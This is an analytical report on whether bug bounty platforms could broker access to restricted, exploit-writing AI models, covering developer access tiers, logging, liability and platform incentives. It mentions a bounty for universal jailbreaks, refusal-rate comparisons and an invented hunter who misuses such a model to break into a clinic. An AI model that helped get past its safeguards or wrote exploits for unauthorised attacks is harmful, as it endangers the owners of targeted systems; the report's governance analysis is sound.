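# Bug bounty platforms as brokers of access to restricted AI: commercial incentives, liability and contracts

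## Bug bounty platforms and restricted AI models

A bug bounty platform is a company that connects organisations wanting their computer systems tested with outside security researchers, who earn money for the flaws they find. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are two of the best known. The payment for a flaw is the bounty, the organisation that offers it is the platform's customer, and the researcher who collects it is a hunter. (HackerOne's own word is "hacker", with no criminal meaning.)

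During 2026, bug bounty platforms gained a possible second use, vetting users on behalf of AI developers. The strongest AI models can now find software flaws and write the code that exploits them, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the most permissive versions for users they have approved. Approving users takes time, and the developer has never dealt with most applicants, whereas a platform may have dealt with them for years.

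### How a bounty works

GitLab, which makes software that programmers use to store and build their code, has run a bounty program through HackerOne since 2018. It also publishes the instructions its staff follow, so an outsider can trace a bounty from start to finish.

The customer first publishes rules stating which systems a hunter may test (the scope), what kinds of testing it allows and what it pays. These rules also give hunters permission to test, because the same testing without the owner's consent may be a crime. When GitLab (2026) revised its policy in January, it strongly recommended that hunters test on a copy of the software running on their own machines, to keep experiments away from the live service.

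Suppose a hunter finds a way to read another user's private files. The hunter writes a report with numbered steps for reproducing the flaw, a proof of concept (code or a recording that demonstrates it) and a description of the damage an attacker could do. HackerOne's triage team then checks whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is within the scope. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives two to four business days for this step, though it marks its timings as provisional.

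GitLab's engineers then take over. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, they usually trust the triage team's check and do not necessarily repeat it. They score the flaw's severity on a standard industry scale, propose a bounty to match and open an internal ticket for the fix. If the flaw is of medium severity or above, GitLab pays part of the bounty at this stage and the rest later, sometimes before anyone has confirmed the fix.

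Hunters must prove their identity to collect a reward. HackerOne's *Receiving Payments* requires a payment method, an approved tax form and an identity check, valid for twelve months, by the verification company Veriff. The names on the tax form and the identity check must match, and HackerOne's *Tax Forms* bars hunters from transferring their profile or sending the reward to a third party. But hunters become eligible for the identity check only after they submit a valid report or earn a reward, so an account can be active for some time before HackerOne has verified the name behind it.

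Each closed report also changes the hunter's reputation score. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a hunter gains seven points for a flaw that the customer resolves, loses five for a report with no valid flaw and loses ten for spam. The score is a fair guide to who files real flaws and who wastes the customer's time, but a much weaker guide to honesty, because a hunter who found ten flaws, reported nine and sold the other to criminals would have the same score as one who had found only nine and reported them all.

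### Public and private programs

A public program is open to every hunter on the platform, while a private program is visible only to invited hunters and its reports stay confidential. Every program on HackerOne starts private and can stay that way. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* warns that reports can increase five- to tenfold when a program goes public, which gives customers a practical reason to wait.

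An invitation to a private program is the closest thing a platform already has to an approval for a restricted model. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, hackers need an established reputation, no conduct violations and a "signal" (roughly, the average quality of past reports) that is not negative. The customer can also require an identity or background check, or restrict invitations by country. An algorithm then searches "millions of hackers" for suitable candidates, considering only those with at least one valid report or more than 25 points from practice hacking contests.

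One valid report is a lenient requirement. The customer also sets a target for the number of valid reports every 30 days, and HackerOne keeps inviting hunters until it receives that many. This is sensible for ordinary bug hunting, where a poor choice of hunter mostly wastes an hour of somebody's reading time. A poor choice of user for a model that writes attacks could do much more harm, and the number of reports is weak evidence of whether the choice was good.

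Once a hunter has earned a few bounties, the platform has their verified name, their tax and payment details, and any conduct violations on file. It also has evidence of which kinds of flaw the hunter is good at finding and what customers thought of each report. For hunters in the stricter private programs, it may also have the result of a background check.

### Why developers restrict cyber models

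Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or use it in an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same answer would help a programmer preparing a patch and a thief with a stolen copy of the code. Testers also write exploits, meaning working attacks, because customers want proof that a flaw matters before they pay, and a criminal can use the same exploit immediately.

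Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. A July study using what was then a leading model for such work had produced fewer than a fifth as many.

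Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that screen what users ask, but both measures also block defenders. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports testing its models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for security work and to refuse less, completed 95%.

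A developer that cannot judge a request can instead check who is making it and give more capability to users it has more reason to trust. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to Shao, Anthropic's Glasswing program and Google's Fairwind program also give vetted users capabilities that the public versions of the companies' models may block.

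### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the program.

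In August OpenAI split the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. It has since adjusted them as new models came out. The tiers as of December 2026 are described below.

| Access | Who can get it | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
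| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | All of the above, the newer general models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

The second column matters most to hunters who work alone. In August, OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. It now says that individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few may hold Red as an exception. Blue helps with reviewing code or analysing malware, but in OpenAI's August test it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it leaves the standard safeguards in place. Most independent hunters on bug bounty platforms therefore cannot get access on their own to the models that are best at writing exploits.

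Even for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, and OpenAI does not offer the program in every region. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. At least once, OpenAI removed access from a number of Blue accounts because of its own technical error and told the users to apply again. Alenezi, who reports being a certified hunter, writes in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* on OpenAI's forum that the identity check kept failing and starting over. This is a single complaint, but a platform that already knew the hunter might have resolved it quickly.

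Organisations go through a different process. OpenAI approves the organisation, and the organisation's administrators choose which of its own people get access. OpenAI thus already lets others choose individual users, but only within their own organisation. It forbids approved organisations to resell access or extend it to outsiders. Security firms in its partner program may use the models in work for their clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the firm.

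Hunters are outsiders to the platform they work through, so a platform with an ordinary Red approval could not pass its access on to them without a separate agreement with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that HackerOne already has a part in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-backed project to help open-source maintainers repair flaws, but that work is different from choosing who may use a model.

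### The platform as access broker

A platform that took on that job would be an access broker, an intermediary that vets, vouches for or supplies the users of a restricted model. The term has an unrelated meaning in cybersecurity, where an "access broker" or "initial access broker" is usually a criminal who breaks into company networks and sells access to other criminals, such as ransomware gangs.

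The obvious attraction of a bug bounty platform for a developer is its scale. HackerOne has millions of accounts, compared with 2,000 organisations and workspaces in Daybreak, although many of the accounts have probably done little or nothing. Even the active minority is likely to be more people than a developer would want to assess one at a time. The platform already has records on these people, which would take a newcomer years to build up.

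The most valuable thing a bug bounty platform can offer an AI developer may be its knowledge of who has permission to attack which systems. A developer can buy identity checks from many companies, as HackerOne does from Veriff, but this knowledge is harder to buy. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, yet a request to break a bank's login page looks the same with or without the bank's consent. If the bank runs its bounty program through a platform, the platform knows the scope and, for a private program, which hunters it invited. It could therefore confirm the permission, which a passport or security key cannot do.

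In exchange, the developer gives up some control over who gets access. It would know applicants mostly through the platform's files, and it would have trouble spotting people the platform should have rejected. It could still monitor approved users and cut them off, but an attack may have begun by then. A developer that used several platforms would also have to oversee several standards, and a hunter rejected by one platform could try another. Criminals would have a new reason to steal a well-regarded hunter's account, or to build up a good record and then misuse it.

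The two possible mistakes also harm different people. Refusing an honest hunter deprives them of a useful tool and may lose the platform some business, while much of the harm from approving a dishonest one falls on strangers whose systems the hunter attacks. Platforms earn money from customers who pay for testing, so they gain when hunters are busy, and their terms disclaim responsibility for what hunters do. A scandal would hurt platforms too, so they have some reason to be careful. Anyone considering relying on a platform to vet hunters has to decide whether that reason is strong enough to make it refuse the dishonest ones.

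## Establishing what the platform would do for the AI developer

An AI developer could give a bug bounty platform a job as small as checking passports or as large as deciding who gets a login. The more it hands over, the more it depends on the platform's care. There are roughly five possible arrangements, listed here from the least delegated to the most:

1. Own use: the platform uses the model on its own systems.
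2. Product use: the platform builds the model into products for its customers.
3. Identity checking: the platform confirms who a hunter is, and the developer decides whether to approve them.
4. Recommendation: the platform puts forward named hunters, and the developer decides.
5. Full brokerage: the platform approves hunters itself and gives them access under its own account.

Where a real deal falls on this list depends on who holds the account, who approves the user, who sees the logs and who can cut off access. The account is the login or API key (a code that identifies a customer's software to the developer) used to send requests to the model. Logs are records of what users asked and what the model did, and they are usually the best evidence of misuse.

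| Arrangement | Holds the account | Approves the user | Sees the logs | Can cut access off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | Platform | Developer approves the platform, which picks its staff | Developer and platform | Developer or platform |
| Product use | Platform | Developer approves the platform; customer switches the model on | Developer and platform; customer sees results | Developer, platform or customer |
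| Identity checking | Hunter | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Recommendation | Hunter | Developer, on the platform's advice | Developer | Developer, perhaps at the platform's request |
| Full brokerage | Platform | Platform | Platform; developer may be unable to tell hunters apart | Platform for one hunter; developer perhaps only for all of them |

The entries for own use and product use reflect how developers run their programs now. The other three show the most likely design, and a contract could change any of them. Under own use and product use, the platform has access to the model but doesn't choose hunters. With identity checks and recommendations, it influences which hunters get access but may never have access itself. Full brokerage is the only arrangement in which the platform both has access to the model and chooses hunters.

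A developer can read logs only if it keeps them, and some business customers have "zero data retention", so the developer does not store their requests. OpenAI does not include zero retention with Daybreak access by default. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported in August that OpenAI would closely monitor organisations in the Red tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for vetted security professionals, requires users to accept data retention, although organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work.

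### Own use: HackerOne and Project Glasswing

HackerOne joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in July 2026. HackerOne (2026) said it would use Claude Mythos 5 to strengthen its own defences. It would also test the model's ability to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, rank flaws by their effect on a business and write fixes. It ruled out using the model on customer programs, so hunters could not apply for access through the deal.

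In October Anthropic opened a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the most permissive tier. That tier allows an organisation up to 25 users, all from the team named in its application, and every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards the limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again. A platform with this approval could not become a broker by quietly adding hunters to its account.

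### Product use: OpenAI's models in HackerOne's software

The second deal goes further because HackerOne's customers benefit from the model directly. In September, HackerOne (2026) made OpenAI's cyber models available in three products that help companies find and fix flaws: H1 Code Security Audit, H1 Code and H1 Remediation. The models are off unless the customer switches them on. HackerOne's software can then use them to look for flaws, check results and trace each flaw to its cause. The customer receives the findings with a plan for fixing them.

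HackerOne gets the models through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI started for security firms in June 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that partners had announced more than 35 products and services.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers partners two ways to use its model for customers. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into software that does a limited job and returns selected results. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the finished work. The model stays with the partner in both cases. OpenAI says the safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed testing scope, logging and human oversight, depending on the work.

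Anthropic has similar categories. It accepts applications for managed services and for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. A HackerOne tool that let hunters type requests to a restricted cyber model would probably belong in the last category, so a platform could not avoid the restriction just by calling its brokerage a product.

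WIT, a reseller, describes HackerOne's Code Security Audit as a review by "vetted engineers" with the help of software. HackerOne did not specify in its announcement of the deal whether those engineers can prompt OpenAI's models. If they can, and if some of them are outside contractors, HackerOne may already be choosing a small group of outsiders to use a restricted model. A developer considering HackerOne as a broker should ask about this, because the answer would be the best available evidence of how HackerOne chooses them.

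### Patch the Planet

HackerOne's work on Patch the Planet, the OpenAI-backed project to repair open-source software, is not brokerage, even though it involves a restricted model, outside researchers and a bug bounty platform.

OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers used the restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber, then OpenAI's specialised cyber model. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers covered 19 software projects, found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 sets of code changes, of which maintainers had already accepted 37. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers reviewed every security finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models also produced many false alarms.

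OpenAI gives the maintainers of participating projects ChatGPT Pro, credits for running its models and conditional access to Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws in code. These benefits do not include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

HackerOne's job begins once someone has found a flaw. Sherrets and Singh, who both work for HackerOne, write in *Patch the Planet* that it provides "the shared intake, triage, and tracking layer", where researchers and maintainers manage reports and coordinate when to publish them. OpenAI pays for the program, which shows that it trusts HackerOne to handle sensitive reports about unrepaired flaws. That trust is relevant to a future broker, but HackerOne did not choose the engineers who used the model.

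### Identity checking

When a platform only checks that hunters are who they claim to be, each hunter applies to the developer and holds their own account. The developer still has to judge whether the hunter should have access to the model.

Specialist companies already do this work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona, a verification company, may contact an organisation that has applied for Daybreak to check that the business is genuine. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself before it decides. A bug bounty platform in Persona's place could also confirm that the person named on the passport owns a particular hunter profile, which would make it harder to apply with a stranger's good record.

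An intermediary can do even less than that. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, lets business customers apply to Anthropic's program from inside its software. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, which describes the program as it was before October, says that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic and that Cursor takes on none of the obligations. Cursor checks every two hours whether Anthropic has approved the customer. After approval, the customer's administrator can turn the model on for a chosen group. Bug bounty platforms might well like these terms, since they could advertise access without taking responsibility for any customer. The developer would have somewhat less paperwork but would still do all the vetting.

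The closest existing case that involves hunters is a different Anthropic program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It pays up to $35,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model past its safeguards across many requests, and focuses on questions about biological threats. Hunters apply to Anthropic, which decides whom to accept and invites them through HackerOne. They must open their Claude account with an email address that HackerOne issues, and they get free use of a model for testing.

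That process gives hunters access to a model with HackerOne's help, but HackerOne does not choose the hunters. The model is also not a restricted cyber model, because it keeps its safeguards for the hunters to try to break. A future broker could still copy the email requirement. When every account uses a platform email address, the developer can match suspicious activity to a hunter's profile instead of guessing from a name.

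### Recommending named hunters

To recommend a hunter, the platform would have to judge the hunter's character and skill as well as confirm their identity. It might state that the hunter has found serious flaws in banking software, has no conduct violations and has an invitation to test a particular bank until March. The developer could check some of this and would have to trust the platform for the rest.

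Anthropic already uses a weak form of this evidence. It allows individuals, including bug bounty hunters, to apply for Defense Access, and advises them to check that links to their bug bounty profiles work. But applicants choose which links to send, and a public profile may leave out what the platform knows privately, such as a customer's complaint. A recommendation from the platform would be much stronger evidence if the platform had to search its private files and report what it found.

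AI developers may not need a platform's help with basic access. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research site, reported getting through an earlier version of the process in three hours and twenty-seven minutes. This is one applicant's experience, but it suggests that a platform would have trouble competing on speed.

The need is greater for advanced testing. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws, but Anthropic lists penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) and exploit development under Red Team Access, for which only organisations can apply. As with OpenAI's Red tier, a hunter who works alone has no ordinary way to get access, however good their record.

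A platform's recommendation would not be enough to open that route, because Anthropic also requires Red Team organisations to use devices they control, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks. A hunter using a personal laptop would fail at least the first of these requirements. Either the developer would have to accept weaker controls for individuals, or the platform would have to supply the missing ones, for instance by making hunters work on a remote computer that it runs and monitors.

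Recommendation could also turn into brokerage without anyone deciding that it should. If a platform sends 500 names a month and the developer approves 498 of them after a glance, the developer still formally makes every decision, but the platform is choosing the users. An outsider judging such an arrangement should ask how many recommendations the developer rejects, and why.

### Full brokerage

A full broker would get one approval from the developer and then admit hunters under its own account. Current rules do not allow this. OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak organisations or partners pass their access to outsiders. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people from the team named in the application. If an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for itself.

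A platform could get some of its hunters access by employing them. It might hire a few dozen of the best, name them as its testing team and sell their work as a managed service. That seems compatible with both developers' rules, provided that the developer accepts the hires as genuine staff. It would help those hunters and the customers who pay for their time, but not the thousands of others whose records make the platform attractive as a broker.

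As of early December 2026, none of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Synack or Immunefi appears to have announced that it vets or recommends individual hunters for access to a restricted cyber model. They may have unannounced deals, and other platforms such as YesWeHack or Intigriti may have deals too. Bugcrowd calls itself a "broker between organizations and the security community" and an auditor of talent, but it is describing how it matches people with paid testing work. The AI developers have continued to choose users themselves. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

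Full brokerage is thus still a proposal, and the existing deals are evidence only about lighter arrangements. If HackerOne's use of Mythos 5 goes well, a developer will have some reason to trust HackerOne's internal security. The developer still will not know whether HackerOne would turn away a hunter who brings in a lot of business, because HackerOne has not had to make that decision for a restricted model.

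### The same misuse under three arrangements

Mara, an invented bug bounty hunter, has 30 valid reports, a clean background check and an invitation to test a bank. In March the platform warned her after another customer complained that she had probed a server outside its scope. In June she gets access to an AI model that can write exploits. She tests the bank as agreed for two weeks, then uses the model to break into a medical clinic without permission and copy its patient records.

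Suppose first that the platform only checked Mara's identity. It correctly told the developer that her passport was genuine and that the hunter profile was hers. The developer read her application and approved her. It never learned of the March warning because it had not asked. The developer made the decision and holds most of the evidence. Its logs show the requests under Mara's own account, which it can close without affecting anyone else. Investigators need the platform mainly to confirm who she is. The platform would bear more responsibility if the passport had been an obvious fake.

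Now suppose the platform recommended her. The dispute would centre on the March warning, because the platform told the developer that Mara was suitable while it had a reason for doubt on file. A member of staff may have read the complaint and reasonably judged it to be an honest mistake about the scope, or nobody may have looked. The developer cannot tell which from the recommendation, so it needs the platform's notes from the time. The developer also has questions to answer, since it made the final decision and could have asked about complaints.

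Neither company was well placed to catch the attack alone. The developer could see requests aimed at the clinic's server but did not know whether the clinic had agreed to them. The platform could have confirmed at once that the clinic was not a customer, but it could not see the requests. The companies would have caught Mara sooner if the developer had sent the platform the names of the systems she was testing, though this would have meant sharing some sensitive information about honest hunters too.

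Full brokerage changes the evidence most. Mara signs in to the platform, which passes her requests to the developer under its own account, along with those of perhaps 3,000 other hunters. The developer can see that someone used the platform's account to attack a clinic, but may not be able to tell who. Anthropic offers organisations an activity feed that administrators can filter by user or API key, but this identifies Mara only if she has her own login or key. Network addresses might not help either. By default, OpenAI requires organisations to list the addresses from which their software may reach GPT-6 Cyber. If a broker sent everything through its own servers, the developer would see the same few addresses wherever the hunter was.

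To identify Mara, the developer must therefore ask the platform to match the time of the attack against its sign-in records. The platform approved her, so it would be supplying evidence of its own mistake. An honest platform might do this within the hour, but a less honest one could delay, report that the records were incomplete or blame a stolen password. The developer would have little evidence to contradict it.

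Cutting Mara off is also harder. The platform can block her alone, but a developer that cannot tell hunters apart can only suspend the whole account, which would stop 3,000 people's work. It might reasonably hesitate, and the attack would continue in the meantime. Separate logins for each hunter, with logs that the developer stores itself, would solve much of this problem. But the developer would then have to monitor 3,000 users, which is a large part of the work it had hoped to hand to the platform.

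## Working out what the platform gains and risks with each approval

When a bug bounty platform approves a hunter for a restricted cyber model, it can expect to earn more if the hunter uses the model to find flaws, and to lose money and customers if the hunter uses it to commit a crime. Weighing that gain against that loss helps predict whom the platform will approve. Comparing them with what everyone else gains and loses shows whether it will approve too many people or too few.

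None of the main platforms appears to broker access yet, so any estimate has to start from how they earn money now.

### Income that depends on hunters

HackerOne's fee on rewards is the clearest link between hunters' work and the platform's income. HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2024) set the fee at 20% of each reward, unless the customer's order form gives a different figure. The customer pays it on top of the reward, so a $5,000 bounty costs the customer $6,000 and brings HackerOne $1,000. If a stronger model helps a hunter earn more bounties, HackerOne collects more in fees.

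HackerOne also sells subscriptions, listing twelve months of its platform at $500,000 on Amazon's software marketplace, plus a charge if rewards exceed the amount the customer committed to in advance. Many customers probably pay a different price, since HackerOne also offers private quotes. One more hunter does not change the price of a subscription. But a customer that gets few useful reports is less likely to renew, so subscription income depends on the hunters as a group and responds slowly to changes in their work.

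The link between bounties and platform revenue is weaker at the French platform YesWeHack. Under its *Terms and Conditions* (2025), the customer pays a flat fee and deposits the money for rewards separately, so an additional bounty earns YesWeHack nothing until the customer renews or buys more. Under Bugcrowd's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2025), each order sets the fee. Customers also pay into a pool for rewards, and Bugcrowd credits or returns whatever is left. The terms do not show whether Bugcrowd's fee rises with what hunters earn.

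Some of the platforms' newer income has little to do with hunters. In May 2026, Bugcrowd (2026) started selling training environments to AI developers. Each environment contains real open-source software with a flaw. A model tries to find, exploit and fix the flaw, and an automatic scorer grades every step. The developer uses the scores to improve the model through reinforcement learning. Bugcrowd offers hundreds of thousands of these environments and reports that leading developers already use them. The technology came from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd bought in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026).

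Bugcrowd made the environments without customer data or hunters' work, so it could sell just as many with half as many hunters. The sales still matter for vetting because they turn AI developers into customers that Bugcrowd will want to keep.

In April, HackerOne also launched h1 Validation, which uses AI and human experts to work out which reported flaws an attacker could exploit. Demand for it should grow as companies receive more reports, whether people or AI wrote them.

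| Source of income | How the platform charges | Effect of one more active hunter |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's fee on rewards | 20% of each reward by default | Rises with each additional bounty |
| HackerOne's subscriptions | $500,000 a year at list price | Little until the customer renews |
| YesWeHack's programs | Flat fee | Little until the customer renews |
| Bugcrowd's programs | Set in each order | Depends on the order |
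| Bugcrowd's training environments | No public price | None |
| HackerOne's h1 Validation | No public price | Small and indirect |

HackerOne's income from rewards is probably growing. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview that payments to hunters rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and faster still in the third quarter (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). But the number of reports has grown much more. HackerOne announced in April that submissions had risen 76% in a year, and *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) puts the third-quarter increase at 130%. HackerOne therefore seems to be checking more reports for every dollar of bounty on which it collects a fee.

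The platform could also charge the AI developer or the hunter for each approval. That income would depend on approvals more directly than any of its present income does.

### What a larger crowd is worth

A platform may gain much less from an approval than the hunter's extra earnings suggest. Hunters compete for the same flaws, and customers usually pay only the first hunter to report each one. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. If a hunter with a restricted model finds a flaw that someone else would have reported a week later, the customer pays one bounty and the platform collects one fee either way.

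Older research explains why platforms still want many hunters. Maillart and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that a hunter's chance of finding another new flaw in the same program falls sharply, and that rising rewards do not make up for it. Hunters therefore have a reason to move to other programs, and customers need new hunters. Maillart and colleagues also found that launching a new program draws reports away from existing ones. If hunters move this readily, a platform that could offer them a restricted model might attract some from its rivals, which would make each approval more valuable to the platform.

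This argument assumes that hunters differ from one another, but hunters who use the same model may well find the same flaws. Lee reports that this already happens with open-source code, where several people run AI scanners on the same files and submit the same results. The first hundred hunters to get a restricted model might report many new flaws, and the next thousand far fewer. Later approvals would then be worth less to the platform and to everyone else.

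A bigger crowd of hackers may not even suit the customer. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) models a firm with a single undiscovered flaw in its system. The firm and many hackers search for the flaw at the same time. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a fixed amount for the difficulty of the search. A hacker who finds the flaw either claims a reward from the firm or misuses the flaw, whichever pays more.

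Some hackers in this model have so little to gain from misuse that they would search only for a bounty. Others would attack without a bounty but will report the flaw if the reward is large enough. A few can make more from an attack than the firm is willing to pay. In one illustration, a reward of $150,000 leads twenty hackers who could make that much from misuse to report the flaw instead, but two who could make $210,000 still attack.

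Zhou and Hui prove that offering a bounty always makes the firm in their model more secure. But the bounty can cost the firm more than it saves if it attracts many people who were never a threat, because the firm has to pay them whenever they find the flaw first. The best reward for the firm can also fall as more of these people take part.

The model leaves out platforms and AI, so it cannot predict what a broker would earn. But it suggests that customers will not pay for an ever larger crowd of hunters, which limits what a platform can gain by approving more people. It also shows why bounties cannot keep every hunter honest. Zhou and Hui cite Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the top reward in its public program was $10,000. A restricted AI model could make it much easier for a hunter tempted by that kind of money to find a valuable flaw.

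### The cost of AI-written reports

Platforms also have reasons to turn hunters away, and the most pressing at the moment is the flood of reports written with AI. Ellis (2026), who founded Bugcrowd, writes in *Needle problem?* that producing a report with AI now takes almost no effort. Ellis says that obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible false report takes a skilled person an hour to disprove.

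Ellis recounts a conference talk in which Joe Miller said that submissions to Microsoft, which handles its own reports, had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. About 24% now lead to no fix, down from a peak of 42%, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue does not exist. If every report that led to no fix took an hour, Microsoft would spend 2,400 hours a month on them, the full-time work of about 15 people.

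A platform that checks reports for its customers has the same problem. HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, a page advertising its checking service, puts the share of invalid submissions at 60–80%. Anthropic's *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* reports that HackerOne's AI tool, Hai, cut the time to check a report from 20 minutes to 5. According to Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, AI agents now process close to half of all reports, mostly the clear-cut ones. HackerOne has also had to hire more people to check the rest.

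Too many poor reports can also drive customers away, and a platform loses income whenever a program it hosts closes. Elastic, a software company that has typically received 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as not useful. According to Splunk, the strain led the software project curl to stop paying bounties, Superthread to close its program and Winston AI to temporarily close its public one. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze its open-source bounty program. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) says that GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme.

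HackerOne has responded by tightening its entry rules. According to Lee, hunters must now verify their identity before they submit anything to a bounty program, rather than after their first valid report or reward. HackerOne introduced this rule between July and September. Vulnerability disclosure programs, which often pay nothing, remain open to all. Bugcrowd rewards accuracy by checking reports from its most reliable hunters sooner, giving those hunters a badge and favouring them for private programs.

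HackerOne will evidently restrict hunters when lax rules cost it money. The flood of bad reports gives platforms a strong reason to prefer accurate hunters but only a weak one to look for dishonest ones, because a criminal who writes good reports adds nothing to the expense. The new identity check helps with both problems, since it also makes a criminal easier to identify afterwards.

Ellis regards limits on who may submit reports as a stopgap, because a real flaw needs fixing no matter who finds it. That objection is weaker against restricting access to a model, since a hunter without the model can still report flaws. Ellis also accepts some of the blame for the industry's older habit of competing on volume, which squeezed companies' margins and led them to seek still more volume to compensate. A business in that position will find it hard to refuse a productive hunter, or to pay for a background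 check that brings in no revenue.

### Customers, AI developers and automated testing

Customers also pay a platform to judge which hunters to trust. Bugcrowd's terms separate vetted hunters from the general population, and only vetted hunters get invitations to private programs. Ellis reports that programs have been quietly moving from public to private. Customers who make that move rely more on the platform's choice of hunters, so they would have more reason to leave the platform if one of those hunters turned out to be a criminal.

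But customers notice slow triage much sooner than careless vetting. In October, a reviewer on HackerOne's Amazon listing complained that HackerOne often missed its agreed times for checking reports by months. Lee reports that HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours that month, so the delays may mostly affect less urgent ones. Nobody complains about a careless approval unless somebody discovers a crime and connects it to the platform.

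AI developers would be more likely to make that connection, and they are important customers. OpenAI runs its security and safety bounty programs on Bugcrowd (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). By March 2026, the security program had paid rewards for 409 flaws in just under three years. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward to as much as $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic is a customer of HackerOne and also a supplier it depends on, because HackerOne's checking tool uses Claude.

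A developer unhappy with a platform's vetting could therefore end the brokerage, take its bounty program elsewhere and stop supplying models for the platform's products. It would have other ways to get its systems tested. In November, for example, OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. The risk of losing a developer gives a platform good reason to vet carefully, but also to keep quiet about any misuse the developer has not noticed.

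Platforms also have a commercial reason to refuse hunters, because they have begun to sell automated tests that compete with hunters' work. Bugcrowd advertises early access to Savant Pathseeker, software that carries out penetration tests, and SecurityInformed's *HackerOne* describes a similar service that HackerOne was previewing. HackerOne keeps the whole price of an automated test, less its costs, but earns only a 20% fee on a bounty. It might therefore prefer to reserve a restricted model for its own product and refuse even honest hunters.

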